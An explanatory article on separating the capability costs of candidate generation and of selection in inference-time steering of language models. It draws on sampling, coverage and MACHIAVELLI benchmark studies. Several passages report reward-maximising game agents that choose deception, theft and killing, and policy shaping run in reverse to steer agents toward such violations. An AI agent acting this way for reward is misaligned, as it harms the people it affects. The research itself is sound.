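# Separating the capability costs of candidate generation and selection in inference-time steering

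## What the two costs are and how they add up

Inference-time steering changes a trained language model's outputs while it runs, without changing its weights. Developers use it to make a model safer or more helpful without the expense of more training. In one common form, the model writes several answers to the same prompt and a second program, such as a reward model or a safety classifier, picks one to show the user. If the steered system then does worse on mathematics or programming tests, the model may have written worse answers because the developer made its sampling more random to get more variety, or the second program may have chosen badly among answers that were as good as before. These faults have different remedies, but the usual way of reporting the loss does not distinguish between them.

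### How a language model samples an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities, and the temperature T enters as a divisor:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software draws one token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

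*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on randomness in AI agents, applies the formula to a toy vocabulary of four actions. A customer-service agent can look up an order (logit 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask for clarification (1.0) or deny the request (−1.0).

| Next action | Chance at T = 0.5 | Chance at T = 1 | Chance at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 87% | 64% | 45% |
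| Escalate the case | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| Ask for clarification | 4% | 14% | 21% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 2% | 8% |

Temperature never changes the ranking of the four options. A higher temperature narrows the gaps between their probabilities, so the least likely option goes from about one chance in a thousand to one in thirteen. As T approaches zero, sampling converges to always picking the top token, which is greedy decoding.

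Even a small chance of a bad token at each step matters because an answer contains many tokens. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a 3% chance per step, which makes the probability of at least one implausible token in 500 tokens 1 − 0.97^500, or practically 1. The model then continues from the bad token as it would from any other. Temperature alone never reduces a token's probability to zero, so most systems add a truncation rule that does. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The generation settings are the temperature, truncation rule and prompt, which together determine how the system samples its candidates.

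The parts of these settings interact. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* that three widely used software packages apply temperature before truncation, so top-p sets its cutoff using probabilities that temperature has already flattened. At one step of a story by Llama-3.1-8B, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 enlarged the set that top-p kept from 4 tokens to 51,845. They also ran coding agents on 50 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. With top-p, the agents resolved 46% of the issues at temperature 1 and none at 1.5. With top-nσ, which keeps only tokens whose logits lie within a set number of standard deviations of the highest, they resolved 52% at both temperatures. No program chose among finished answers in either case, so the whole 46-point fall came from generation.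 Temperature alone did not cause it, since the same increase did not lower the resolution rate under top-nσ.

### How a selector picks from the pool

The N answers that a system samples for one prompt form its candidate pool, and the rule that picks one of them is the selector. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known procedure, best-of-N. The system draws N answers independently from the same model, scores each with a reward model, and returns the answer with the highest score. That score is a proxy reward, an imperfect measure of the quality the developer wants, such as the correctness of a proof.

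Reranking is the broader term for reordering finished candidates by a second score and returning the top one. In rejection sampling, the system tests each candidate separately against a threshold and returns one that passes, so it can reject every candidate. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026), critics eliminate candidates before a round of pairwise comparisons, and a prompt counts as a failure if no candidate survives. A strict filter can therefore fail a prompt on which every candidate was correct, which cannot happen with best-of-N. Voting needs no scorer, since the system returns the most common final answer.

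The strength of selection can also vary. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes soft best-of-N, which picks candidate i with probability proportional to exp(λ r_i), where r_i is its proxy reward. A very large λ gives ordinary best-of-N. As λ goes to zero, the choice becomes random. This random choice is the natural baseline for measuring a selector's effect because it draws from the same pool without using the reward.

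### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the capability a system loses because of a measure meant to make it behave better. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the score on a general test suite before safety training minus the score after it. The same subtraction works for steering. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) reports scores for a method whose strength can be adjusted at inference time. Raising the strength from 0 to 2.0 lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 82.22 to 65.50. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, rose from 56.37 to 61.05.

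Numbers like these show that a tax exists and roughly how large it is on a given task. For a system that samples a pool and then selects from it, they don't show how much of the tax comes from each stage, because both stages changed between the two measurements. The tax also combines losses and gains into one net figure. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) makes this point about post-training, where a model stops solving some test items and starts solving others. A fall of 8 points may mean that the model lost 8 items in every hundred, or that it lost 20 and gained 12.

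### The identity

A third measurement locates the loss. Let R be the score of the reference system, meaning the model as people used it before steering, usually with one answer per prompt at its ordinary settings. Let S be the score of the answers that the steered system returns. Between them stands the single-draw score D, the expected score of one candidate taken at random from the steered system's pool, with no selection. Then

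R − S = (R − D) + (D − S)

The first bracket is the generation cost and the second is the selection cost. D cancels on the right-hand side, so the identity holds for any model, selector and test, but it is useful only if D is measured.

Suppose the reference system answers 80% of test questions correctly. A random draw at the temperature used for steering is correct 74% of the time, and the answer a safety classifier selects is correct 72% of the time. The total capability cost is 8 points, of which generation accounts for 80 − 74 = 6 and selection for 74 − 72 = 2. A developer who saw only the 80% and 72% figures might spend months improving the classifier, but a classifier that merely stopped lowering accuracy would recover 2 points. The other 6 would be lost even if the system picked its answers at random. If the random draw had been correct 79% of the time, the generation cost would have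 been 1 point and the selection cost 7, and the developer would have been right to start with the classifier.

The selection cost can be negative, because a good selector returns better answers than a random pick. If the selector in the example had raised the score from 74% to 80%, the tax would have been zero even though sampling had lowered the score by 6 points. A small tax is therefore weak evidence that the generation settings are harmless.

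The split does not show how the selector would have behaved on a different pool. In the example, the 2 points lost to the selector were measured on answers sampled at the steering temperature. Some of that loss may be interaction, the part that appears only when the changed settings and the selector are used together. Isolating it requires a fourth measurement, with the selector run at the reference settings. The section on experiments that correctly attribute an alignment tax covers this design.

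Once the pool exists, measuring D only requires grading every candidate and averaging the grades. A separate run with one answer per prompt also works if it uses the steered system's settings. *Selective Regenerative Decoding* (2026) does this for a family of reasoning methods, with a one-sample baseline that keeps the same non-zero temperature as the methods that draw many samples. A greedy baseline would have served as a reference system but given the wrong D.

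### Why the single-draw score does not depend on N

Drawing 64 answers instead of 4 raises the expected numbers of correct and wrong answers in the same proportion, so the expected quality of the pool doesn't change. Let p be the probability that one draw is correct for a given prompt, and let K be the number of correct answers among N draws. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) states, as part of its first proposition, that the expected value of K is N times p. Dividing by N gives the expected share of correct answers, which is p for every N. Averaging p over the prompts of a test gives D, so D doesn't depend on N either.

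The proof needs only that expectations add up, so it holds even when the draws depend on one another, as long as each has the same chance of success. It fails when the settings change as the pool grows. *Rethinking Neural Decompilation* (2026), a study of turning compiled programs back into source code, mixes candidates from six temperatures between 0 and 1.0. The expected score of a random pick from such a pool is the average of the expected scores at each temperature, weighted by the number of candidates sampled at each, and adding more high-temperature samples would change that average. Prompting the model for an answer unlike its previous ones has a similar effect, because each candidate then comes from a different prompt.

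With fixed settings, a larger pool uses more compute but does not reduce accuracy until a selector acts on it. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) estimates this compute by counting prompt processing once and answer generation N times, so for long answers compute grows almost in proportion to N. If a system loses accuracy as N rises at constant settings, the selector causes the loss. Reward over-optimization, covered in the section on larger pools and imperfect reward models, is a loss of this kind.

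### Coverage and the best possible selector

What does change with N is the room that a selector has. Coverage, also written pass@N, is the share of prompts for which at least one of the N candidates is correct. For a single prompt with independent draws, all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that the pool contains a correct answer is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.74 and N = 4, this comes to 99.5%. An oracle selector, which picks a correct candidate whenever the pool contains one, would reach this figure, the maximum for any selector on the same pool. At the other extreme, a selector that always picked a wrong answer when there was one would be right only if all four candidates were right, which has probability p^N, or 30%. A random pick is right 74% of the time regardless of pool size, so a larger pool increases both how much selection can gain over a random pick and how much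 it can lose.

The formula applies to each prompt separately. Bay and Yearick prove that using the benchmark's average p instead overestimates coverage unless p is the same for every prompt. For example, if a test has two questions, one that the model always gets right and one that it never does, the average p is 0.5 and the formula gives 94% at N = 4, but coverage is 50% however many answers the model writes. In their data, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters was right about 27% of the time on a single draw across the 500 problems of MATH-500. With 256 draws per problem, the formula applied to that average gives almost 100%, while measured coverage was 88%. Voting over the same answers reached 45%. In the terms used above, the selection cost was −18 points for voting and −61 for the oracle.

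Brown and colleagues use an estimator that avoids the averaging mistake. For each problem, they draw N answers and count the C correct ones. They then compute the probability that a random subset of k answers contains no correct ones, which is the number of ways to choose k from the N − C wrong answers divided by the number of ways to choose k from all N. Pass@k is one minus this probability, averaged over problems.

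Dependence between draws affects coverage, the chance that a pool contains a correct answer, but not D. According to *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026), coverage always lies between the largest of the individual success probabilities and their sum, capped at 1, whatever the dependence. For two candidates that are each right half the time, coverage is 50% if they always succeed and fail together, 75% if they are independent, and 100% if one succeeds exactly when the other fails. Making candidates more different from each other can therefore raise coverage without changing D, if the method leaves each candidate's own chance of success unchanged.

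For qualities that come in degrees, the oracle returns the candidate with the highest true score. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, gives an example with four candidates of quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. The oracle gets 0.90, and a random pick averages about 0.74. A judge that gives all four the same score must break the tie at random, so it also averages about 0.74 and its selection cost is zero. Landesberg defines recovery as the selector's gain over a random pick divided by the oracle's gain over a random pick.

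Sunkaraneni and colleagues report the same ratio for software repair with GPT-5.4 nano. A single attempt solved 67.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, their selector reached 76.4% with eight attempts, and the oracle would have reached 79.0%. The selector therefore recovered 9.4 of the 12 available points, or 78.3%. The 9.4 points only approximate the selection gain, because the 67.0% comes from a separate single run rather than the average over the eight attempts. Huang and colleagues use "coverage" in a different sense, to measure how much probability the model gives to the answers that a better system would produce.

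### Where the boundary blurs

The identity is easiest to interpret when the model finishes all its candidates before selection begins, but some steering methods select during generation. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares selection among complete answers, chunks and single tokens. Best-of-N samples complete answers of up to 256 tokens and scores them at the end. Chunk beam search keeps two partial answers, extends each in several ways by 16 tokens, scores the extensions and keeps the best two, which can mean sixteen rounds of selection in one answer. Token-level steering rescores the ten most likely tokens at a single step, raising the probability of those that a value model rates highly. Best-of-N and chunk beam search sampled from the 40 most likely tokens and the token-level method from 10, so the methods differ in more than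 the unit of selection.

In the last two methods, the candidates at each step depend on what the selector kept earlier. A poor choice of second chunk may make every candidate for the third chunk weak, and it is hard to say whether that is a failure of generation or of selection. The arithmetic still works if D is the score with every selection replaced by a random pick. In chunk search, a random pick among fresh extensions is one ordinary draw, so D is the score of plain sampling at the same settings. For token-level steering, D is the score with the value model switched off. But the selection cost then includes the effects, good or bad, of early choices on later candidates, so it no longer measures how well the selector judges a given set of answers.

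D can still be measured for speculative rejection, one of the baselines in *Selective Regenerative Decoding*, even though selection begins before the candidates are complete. A reward model scores the partial candidates, and the system abandons the weak ones to save compute. The abandoned candidates don't affect how the others continue, so an experimenter can let them run to the end for the measurement, grade the full pool, and obtain the same D as for best-of-N.

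## Temperature measured with a perfect checker

Programming problems come with test suites and competition mathematics problems with known answers, so a program can find a correct candidate whenever the pool contains one. The program works as an oracle selector, and its score is the pool's coverage. Because this selector makes no errors, any change in its score with temperature comes from the candidates. But a change in temperature can move coverage and the single-draw score in opposite directions.

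### Why the best temperature depends on the number of draws

In a hypothetical test with two problems, the model at a low temperature solves the first with probability 0.9 per draw and never solves the second. At a high temperature, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.05.

| | Low temperature | High temperature |
|---|---|---|
| First problem, N = 1 | 90% | 60% |
| Second problem, N = 1 | 0% | 5% |
| **Average, N = 1** | **45%** | **32.5%** |
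| First problem, N = 32 | about 100% | about 100% |
| Second problem, N = 32 | 0% | 80.6% |
| **Average, N = 32** | **50%** | **90.3%** |

The low temperature is 12.5 points better with one draw, but the high temperature is better from N = 3 and leads by 40 points at N = 32. The best temperature for each problem is the same at every N, because the problem's coverage, 1 − (1 − p)^N, always rises with p. N changes how much a difference in p on each problem affects average coverage. With 32 draws, the first problem is almost certain to be solved whether p is 0.9 or 0.6, so the fall in p barely lowers its coverage. On the second problem, raising p from 0 to just 0.01 would add 27.5 points of coverage.

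If the reference system is one draw at the low temperature, the identity gives a generation cost of 12.5 points and a selection cost of −57.8 points for the oracle.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give this explanation of why a set of problems favours higher temperatures as N grows. They also argue, incorrectly, from Jensen's inequality that a high temperature helps by increasing the variance of p. The coverage formula is concave in p, so if the average p stays fixed, more spread between problems reduces coverage. This is also why Bay and Yearick found that the average p overestimates coverage. The high temperature does better in the example because it brings the two problems' values of p closer together.

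Their measurements show the same crossing in a real model. They used a version of Mistral-7B trained on preference data and drew 128 answers to each of 200 problems from GSM8K. On the hard problems, which another Mistral model needed more than 64 attempts to solve, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 lowered the single-draw score from 1.43% to 1.24% but raised coverage at 128 draws from 48.75% to 54.07%. On easy problems, the single-draw score fell from 34.18% to 26.40%, while coverage barely changed, from 98.80% to 98.51%. Problems of medium difficulty did worse at 1.1 for every N in the results. The useful temperature range was also narrow, as coverage of the hard problems dropped to 21.66% at 1.2.

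### Whether different temperatures solve different problems

The example assumes the model can solve some problems only at certain temperatures. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, looked for such problems with four Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They drew 1,024 answers per problem at each temperature from 0.1 to 1.2, in steps of 0.1, and one greedy answer at temperature 0. Their five tests were the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a high school mathematics competition with 30 problems a year; the 134 hardest problems of MATH-500; 175 programming problems from LiveCodeBench; and 200 stories from Hi-ToM, with questions about what one character believes about another's beliefs. They graded answers against ground truth to keep reward-model errors out of the results.

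For Qwen3-4B, the share of correct answers was nearly identical at every temperature on all five tests, so the generation cost over this range was close to zero. Wu and colleagues also measured coverage across temperatures, counting a problem as solved if any draw at any temperature solved it. This coverage was 7.3 points higher than with 1,024 draws at the default temperature of 0.6, averaged over the 20 combinations of model and test. The gain ranged from 0.8 points for the 8B model on MATH-500, where the baseline was already 97.0%, to 18.0 points for the 1.7B model on Hi-ToM.

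These two findings are compatible because easy problems, which the models solve at any temperature, dominate the average. A problem the model solves in 2 of 1,024 draws adds almost nothing to the average but counts in full towards coverage. One such AIME problem is to find the number of zeros of sin(7π sin 5x) between 0 and 2π. At temperature 0.7, Qwen3-4B found the right reduction, sin 5x = k/7, in 2 of 1,024 draws. At 0.9 it never found this reduction and typically tried to list approximate crossing points.

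Zero successes in 1,024 draws is weak evidence on its own. If the true success rate at a temperature of 0.9 were also 2 in 1,024, all the draws would fail about 14% of the time. The pooled figure also comes from twelve times as many draws as the baseline, so it might have been higher even if temperature made no difference.

Wu and colleagues ran a control that bears on both doubts. They drew 13,312 answers per problem (13 times 1,024, slightly more than the pooled budget) from Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, all at temperature 0.7. The model solved no problems beyond those it had solved in the first 1,024 draws, whereas spreading draws over the temperatures solved two more of the 30 problems, a gain of 6.67 points. If the failures at 0.7 had been bad luck, about 12,000 more draws should have solved some of those problems.

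However, the control covers only one model and one test, and its gain is smaller than the headline gain for that pair, in which pooling improved Qwen3-4B's AIME 2025 score by 13.3 points, or four problems, over the baseline at 0.6. The control's gain is probably smaller because 0.7 was a better temperature than 0.6 for this test. If so, half of the headline gain came from the choice of baseline and half from mixing.

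Another weakness of large pools is that a checker of final answers accepts lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers, so a model can guess one correctly. For every AIME problem on which at most 32 of 1,024 answers were correct, Wu and colleagues gave GPT-5 the model's correct answers along with human-written solutions and asked whether the model's reasoning was valid. They discarded the answers it rejected. In the control, the model had at first appeared to solve additional problems with 13,312 draws, but GPT-5 judged those solutions invalid.

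Wu and colleagues ran this check only on AIME. The Hi-ToM gains are the hardest to trust, even though the graders required every intermediate belief to be right. At baseline, the 0.6B model had 71.5% coverage on Hi-ToM, compared with 37.0% for the 1.7B model. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that weak models sometimes solve Hi-ToM problems for spurious reasons. Without Hi-ToM, the average gain is 6.6 points.

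They also examined whether the model's own uncertainty could replace the checker. On easy problems at higher temperatures, correct answers had lower entropy than wrong ones, meaning the model concentrated its probability on fewer next tokens. This pattern was unreliable on hard problems, so a selector that chose confident answers could miss many of the rare correct answers that pooling adds.

### One tuned temperature against a mixture

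Wu and colleagues compared a mixture of temperatures with a fixed default. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, compared mixtures with the best single temperature for each budget, giving both the same number of draws. They tested Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-8B, Mistral 7B Instruct and GPT-OSS 20B on LiveCodeBench, MATH-500 and Hi-ToM. For each problem they typically drew 1,500 answers at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, ranging from 0.075 to 4.2.

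They first plotted each problem's success probability against temperature. The curves almost always had a single peak. At temperature zero the model gives the same answer every time, so its success probability is either 0 or 1. At very high temperatures it writes near-random text and almost always fails. A single-peaked curve must therefore either start at 1 and fall, or start at 0, rise to a best temperature and then fall. The evidence for this pattern is that very few problems departed from it, and most of the departures were small enough to be noise. The smooth curves are not independent evidence, because the fitting procedure forces them all into this form.

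Next they worked out the best possible mixture. Let p_ij be the probability that one draw at temperature j solves problem i, and let N_j be the number of draws at that temperature. A problem goes unsolved only if every draw fails, so the average failure rate over n problems is

F = (1/n) Σ_i exp( Σ_j N_j ln(1 − p_ij) ), with Σ_j N_j = N

If the N_j may be fractions, F is convex, so it has no false minima where a solver could get stuck. The solver finds the best fractional allocation, and a search among nearby whole numbers gives one that the system can use. Orly and colleagues chose the mixture using all problems but one, scored it on the remaining problem, and repeated this for every problem, so that no mixture was scored on a problem used to choose it.

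Compared with any one temperature held fixed for all budgets, the optimal mixture was about 10% better for at least some values of N. It had almost no advantage over a temperature tuned to each N. On LiveCodeBench, when both strategies were chosen and scored on the same problems, the mixture was never more than half a percentage point ahead at the tabulated budgets, which went up to 512 draws.

The best single temperature usually rose with the budget:

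| Model | LiveCodeBench, N = 1 → 1,024 | MATH-500, N = 1 → 1,024 | Hi-ToM, N = 1 → 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.9 → 0.9 | 0.2 → 1.2 | 1.125 → 1.575 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.3 → 1.0 | 0.2 → 0.7 | 1.425 → 1.875 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1 → 1.3 | 0.9 → 1.0 | 2.5 → 3.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.7 → 0.7 | 0.2 → 1.0 | 1.05 → 1.575 |

Mistral's results on LiveCodeBench closely resemble the two-problem example. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the model's single-draw score from 18.6% to 14.3% but increased its coverage at 512 draws from 66.0% to 89.1%.

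The very high temperatures in the Hi-ToM column warrant some caution. Orly and colleagues kept only the harder questions of that test and graded the first option the model named. Each question has 15 options, so 16 random guesses would include the right one about 67% of the time. Under this grading, a temperature would look good even if it only made the guesses more varied.

Two effects explain why mixing adds so little. First, splitting the budget leaves every problem with fewer useful draws. Suppose two problems have different best temperatures. A draw solves each problem 4% of the time at its own best temperature, never at the other problem's, and 3% of the time at a compromise temperature. Splitting 64 draws evenly between the two best temperatures gives each problem 32 useful draws and a 73% chance of being solved, while using all 64 at the compromise gives each an 86% chance. For small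 probabilities, splitting is better only when a problem's best success rate is more than twice its rate at the compromise. Splitting also does worse in the earlier two-problem example, where 16 draws at each temperature would average 78%, against 90.3% for 32 at the high one.

The second effect is that the choice of temperature matters for only some problems at a given N. Orly and colleagues define a problem's hardness H as the number of draws needed for a 63% chance of at least one success at its best temperature. The gain from one more draw is e^(−N/H)/H, which is largest when H equals N. Much easier problems are already solved and much harder ones remain unsolved, so the best temperature for the set is roughly the one that works best for problems with H near N. The same temperature tends to work for all of those problems. Harder problems tend to have higher best temperatures, though not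 for every model and test, so the best temperature for the set usually rises with N.

This also makes the tuning fairly robust to the choice of problems. When Orly and colleagues randomly reweighted the problems used to choose the temperature, moderate reweightings almost always reduced coverage on the original set by less than 10% of what was achievable. Small budgets were the exception. With N = 4, the choice for Mistral on LiveCodeBench was much more sensitive to reweighting.

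The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Orly and colleagues stopped at 1,024 draws and excluded problems whose best success rate was below 1 in 1,000, because they could not estimate their curves reliably. The gains that Wu and colleagues report come from problems near or below that cutoff, with a pooled budget of about 12,000 draws. Mixing temperatures may well solve a few more of the hardest problems at that scale. For a pool of 4 to 64 candidates, more typical of steering, the evidence favours tuning one temperature to the pool size N.

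### Losses on a single draw

Average accuracy stayed flat up to temperature 1.2 for one model, Qwen3-4B, but other models can lose accuracy at lower temperatures. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared greedy decoding with sampling at temperature 1.0 without top-p truncation, averaging over 16 to 128 sampled answers per problem, depending on the test. With greedy decoding as the reference system, the generation cost is the gap between the two scores. The table gives the change for the seven models in the paper's main comparison, with losses as negative numbers.

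| Test | Median change, points | Range, points |
|---|---|---|
| MixEval (short answers) | −0.4 | −2.1 to +0.2 |
| MMLU-Redux (multiple choice) | −1.2 | −2.7 to +2.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −3.2 | −11.5 to −0.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | −15.3 | −26.7 to −5.5 |
| Arena-Hard (technical requests) | −4.9 | −7.6 to +0.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general chat) | +0.5 | −2.4 to +2.4 |

Every model lost accuracy on mathematics and programming. Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost the most on HumanEval, falling from 58.5% to 31.8%, while GPT-4-Turbo fell from 89.6% to 84.1%. On GSM8K, the smaller Qwen2 models lost more accuracy, dropping 26.6 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 17.4 at 0.5 billion, compared with 11.5 at 7 billion. A language model judged the answers in the last two rows, so those results lack the perfect checker used in the mathematics and programming tests.

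A perfect checker could more than make up for these losses. On HumanEval, coverage for Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 92.1% with 128 samples. Two ordinary reward models, choosing among the same number of samples, reached only 62.2% and 60.4%. If those samples came from the same temperature-1.0 setting, the reward models gained about 30 points over a random pick, but almost all of that gain offset what sampling had lost. Their final scores were within 4 points of greedy decoding's, so comparing only the final and greedy scores would have hidden a loss of nearly 27 points during generation.

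An example from Song and colleagues shows that a greedy score does not purely measure reasoning either. A boy has paid $60 for 10 karate classes, and his parents will not renew if the cost per class attended exceeds $10. He must attend 6, so he can miss 4. Qwen2-7B-Instruct answered 4 under greedy decoding and was wrong in 89% of 128 samples. Song and colleagues treat the greedy answer as an effective solution, but the model calculated a price of $6 per class and then subtracted that 6 from 10 to get the number of classes. The answer is right by coincidence, so some of the measured loss on this problem is not a loss of correct reasoning.

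### Nearly free and costly ranges

The safe range depends on the model, and this is clearest in programming. The figures below come from single-draw scores that Orly and colleagues measured on LiveCodeBench. The scores exclude problems that a model almost never solved, so they are not comparable between models.

| Model | Best single-draw score | Temperatures that lose less than a tenth of it | First tested temperature that loses more than half |
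|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 40.8% at 0.9 | 0.3 to 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 18.6% at 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% at 0.1 | 0.1 to 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5.1% at 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 1.2 |

A temperature of 1.0 therefore hardly reduces accuracy for two of these models but reduces it considerably for the other two. Too low a temperature can also reduce accuracy. GPT-OSS 20B scored 34.4% at 0.1, more than 6 points below its best.

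In mathematics, Qwen3-4B's single-draw score barely fell at temperatures up to 1.2. Most of the models that Song and colleagues tested lost less than 4 points on GSM8K at 1.0, but the preference-trained Mistral that Slocum and colleagues tested lost nearly 8 points on easy problems between 1.0 and 1.1. At 1.5, Llama-3-8B-Instruct did poorly on both GSM8K and HumanEval. Scores on multiple-choice and short-answer tests fell by at most 3 points at 1.0. Higher temperatures did the least harm in general chat, where six of seven models scored slightly higher on AlpacaEval at 1.0 than under greedy decoding, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct still did relatively well at 1.5.

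Truncation rules such as min-p can raise these limits. An imperfect selector can lower them, if it makes more mistakes on high-temperature candidates.

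## Selection alone: game agents choosing among fixed actions

In multiple-choice text games, the game's author wrote the options in advance, so no model samples them, and only the choice among them can change. This reverses the set-up of the previous section, where the candidates changed and a perfect checker kept selection free of errors. If an agent scores fewer points after a developer adds an ethics classifier, sampling temperature cannot be the cause, though it could be in safety selection over sampled text.

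### The MACHIAVELLI benchmark

In 2023, Pan, Chan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text adventures with more than 572,000 scenes. In each scene, an agent reads a passage and picks one of the listed actions. It earns points as it progresses and achievements for reaching particular places in the story. Labels record thirteen kinds of ethical violation, including deception, stealing and killing, as well as harm to other characters' well-being and several forms of power, such as money and social influence. The games are deterministic, so researchers can read an action's labels from the scene it leads to, as *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) explains. According to *Porting MACHIAVELLI to Inspect*, a language model wrote the labels, which correlate well with human ones.

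The survey *AI Deception* (2023) summarises the original finding that agents trained only for reward reached their goals most often and also behaved unethically most often. The choice of games contributes to this result, because Pan and colleagues picked the 30 test games for their positive correlation between points and harms. These games therefore probably overstate how often reward and ethical behaviour conflict in the full collection.

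### How policy shaping changes one choice

In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) steered game agents without retraining them, a method they call test-time policy shaping. They chose ten of the test games and trained a separate agent on each to maximise points. The agent's network gives each available action a Q-value, an estimate of the future reward from taking it. A softmax turns the Q-values into probabilities, P_RL. They also fine-tuned a small language model, ModernBERT, on other games to create classifiers that predict from a scene and an action whether a given label applies.

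To steer away from one kind of violation, the method converts the classifier's logits C(a) into a second set of probabilities and mixes the two:

P_attr(a) = softmax(−C(a))

π(a) = (1 − α) P_RL(a) + α P_attr(a)

The minus sign favours actions with a low predicted chance of a violation, and removing it steers the agent towards violations instead. When steering for several attributes at once, the method averages their P_attr values. The weight α runs from 0, where the trained agent alone determines the action, to 1, where the classifier alone does.

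In one scene from Mujtaba and colleagues, the player stands over a wounded man and can snap his neck or take his supplies and leave him alive. Suppose the Q-values of these two actions are 2 and 1, respectively, and their logits for killing are 3 and −3. The probabilities are then as follows.

| α | Snap his neck | Leave him alive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| 0.2 | 58.5% | 41.5% |
| 0.5 | 36.7% | 63.3% |
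| 1 | 0.2% | 99.8% |

The formula weakens the agent's preference but does not rule out any action. Sampling from π is equivalent to drawing the action in each scene from the classifier's distribution, P_attr, with probability α, and from the agent's own distribution otherwise. P_attr does not take points into account. This matters most in scenes where no option involves killing, because an accurate classifier gives every option about the same logit. P_attr is then nearly uniform, and the actions drawn from it are close to random.

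### Points, violations and power

The next table gives the averages over the ten games. Points are a percentage of those available, and harm scores are scaled so that an agent choosing at random scores 100.

| Agent | Points | All violations | All power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.98 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.67 | 162.05 | 163.67 |
| Shaped, α = 0.5 | 15.6 ± 0.5 | 100.1 ± 4.0 | 96.4 ± 2.3 |
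| Shaped, α = 1 | 11.9 ± 1.2 | 94.7 ± 10.1 | 87.9 ± 2.0 |
| Artificial conscience | 27.65 | 105.70 | 106.31 |
| Oracle | 13.1 ± 1.2 | 82.3 ± 3.9 | 89.4 ± 11.6 |

The artificial conscience, the training-time baseline, subtracts a penalty from the Q-values of actions that a classifier flags as harmful. The oracle uses the benchmark's labels to minimise violations.

Mujtaba and colleagues steered on one attribute at a time, and their standard deviations measure only the spread between the resulting agents. The spread between games is much larger, especially before steering. Across the ten games, the points-trained agent's deception score was 142 ± 139, compared with 79 ± 14 for the agent steered against deception at α = 0.5.

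In the identity, the random agent's score is the single-draw score D. The selection cost is −17.7 points for the trained agent and −3.6 for the shaped agent at α = 0.5. Selection therefore accounts for all of the 14.1 points that the shaped agent loses relative to the trained agent.

Mujtaba and colleagues also varied α and ran the method in reverse, steering the same trained agents towards violations.

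| α | Points, steering away | Violations, steering away | Power, steering away | Points, steering towards | Violations, steering towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 19.2 ± 0.5 | 106.0 ± 1.9 | 103.1 ± 1.6 | 19.3 ± 0.5 | 107.8 ± 1.7 |
| 0.4 | 16.7 ± 0.5 | 101.8 ± 3.8 | 98.9 ± 2.5 | 17.1 ± 0.7 | 109.3 ± 5.1 |
| 0.6 | 14.9 ± 0.6 | 99.0 ± 4.9 | 94.8 ± 0.8 | 15.6 ± 1.1 | 109.8 ± 6.1 |
| 0.8 | 13.0 ± 0.8 | 96.4 ± 5.2 | 89.9 ± 1.6 | 14.4 ± 0.8 | 109.8 ± 6.3 |

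The trade-off curve is steepest at the start. Raising α from 0 to 0.2 loses 10.5 points, and raising it from 0.2 to 1 loses only 7.3 more. Long games would produce such a curve even with a harmless classifier. Suppose a reward depends on ten correct choices in a row, each among three options, and the trained agent always gets them right. If a random pick replaces the agent's choice 20% of the time, each choice is right with probability 0.8 + 0.2/3, or about 87%, and all ten are right only 24% of the time. At α = 0.5, all ten are right less than 2% of the time.

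Part of the first drop may come from sampling rather than the classifier. If the unsteered agent always took its top-rated action while the shaped agents sampled from the softmax, sampling would account for some of the 10.5 points. A run of the mixing formula at α = 0 would settle this, but the results don't include one.

### What the lost points consist of

Suppose a scene offers a theft worth 5 points, an honest job worth 4 and a rest worth nothing. An agent that avoids theft can earn at most 4, so it loses 1 point to a true conflict between the objectives. If a classifier wrongly flags the honest job as well and the agent rests, it loses the other 4 points to selector error. A better classifier would recover only those 4 points.

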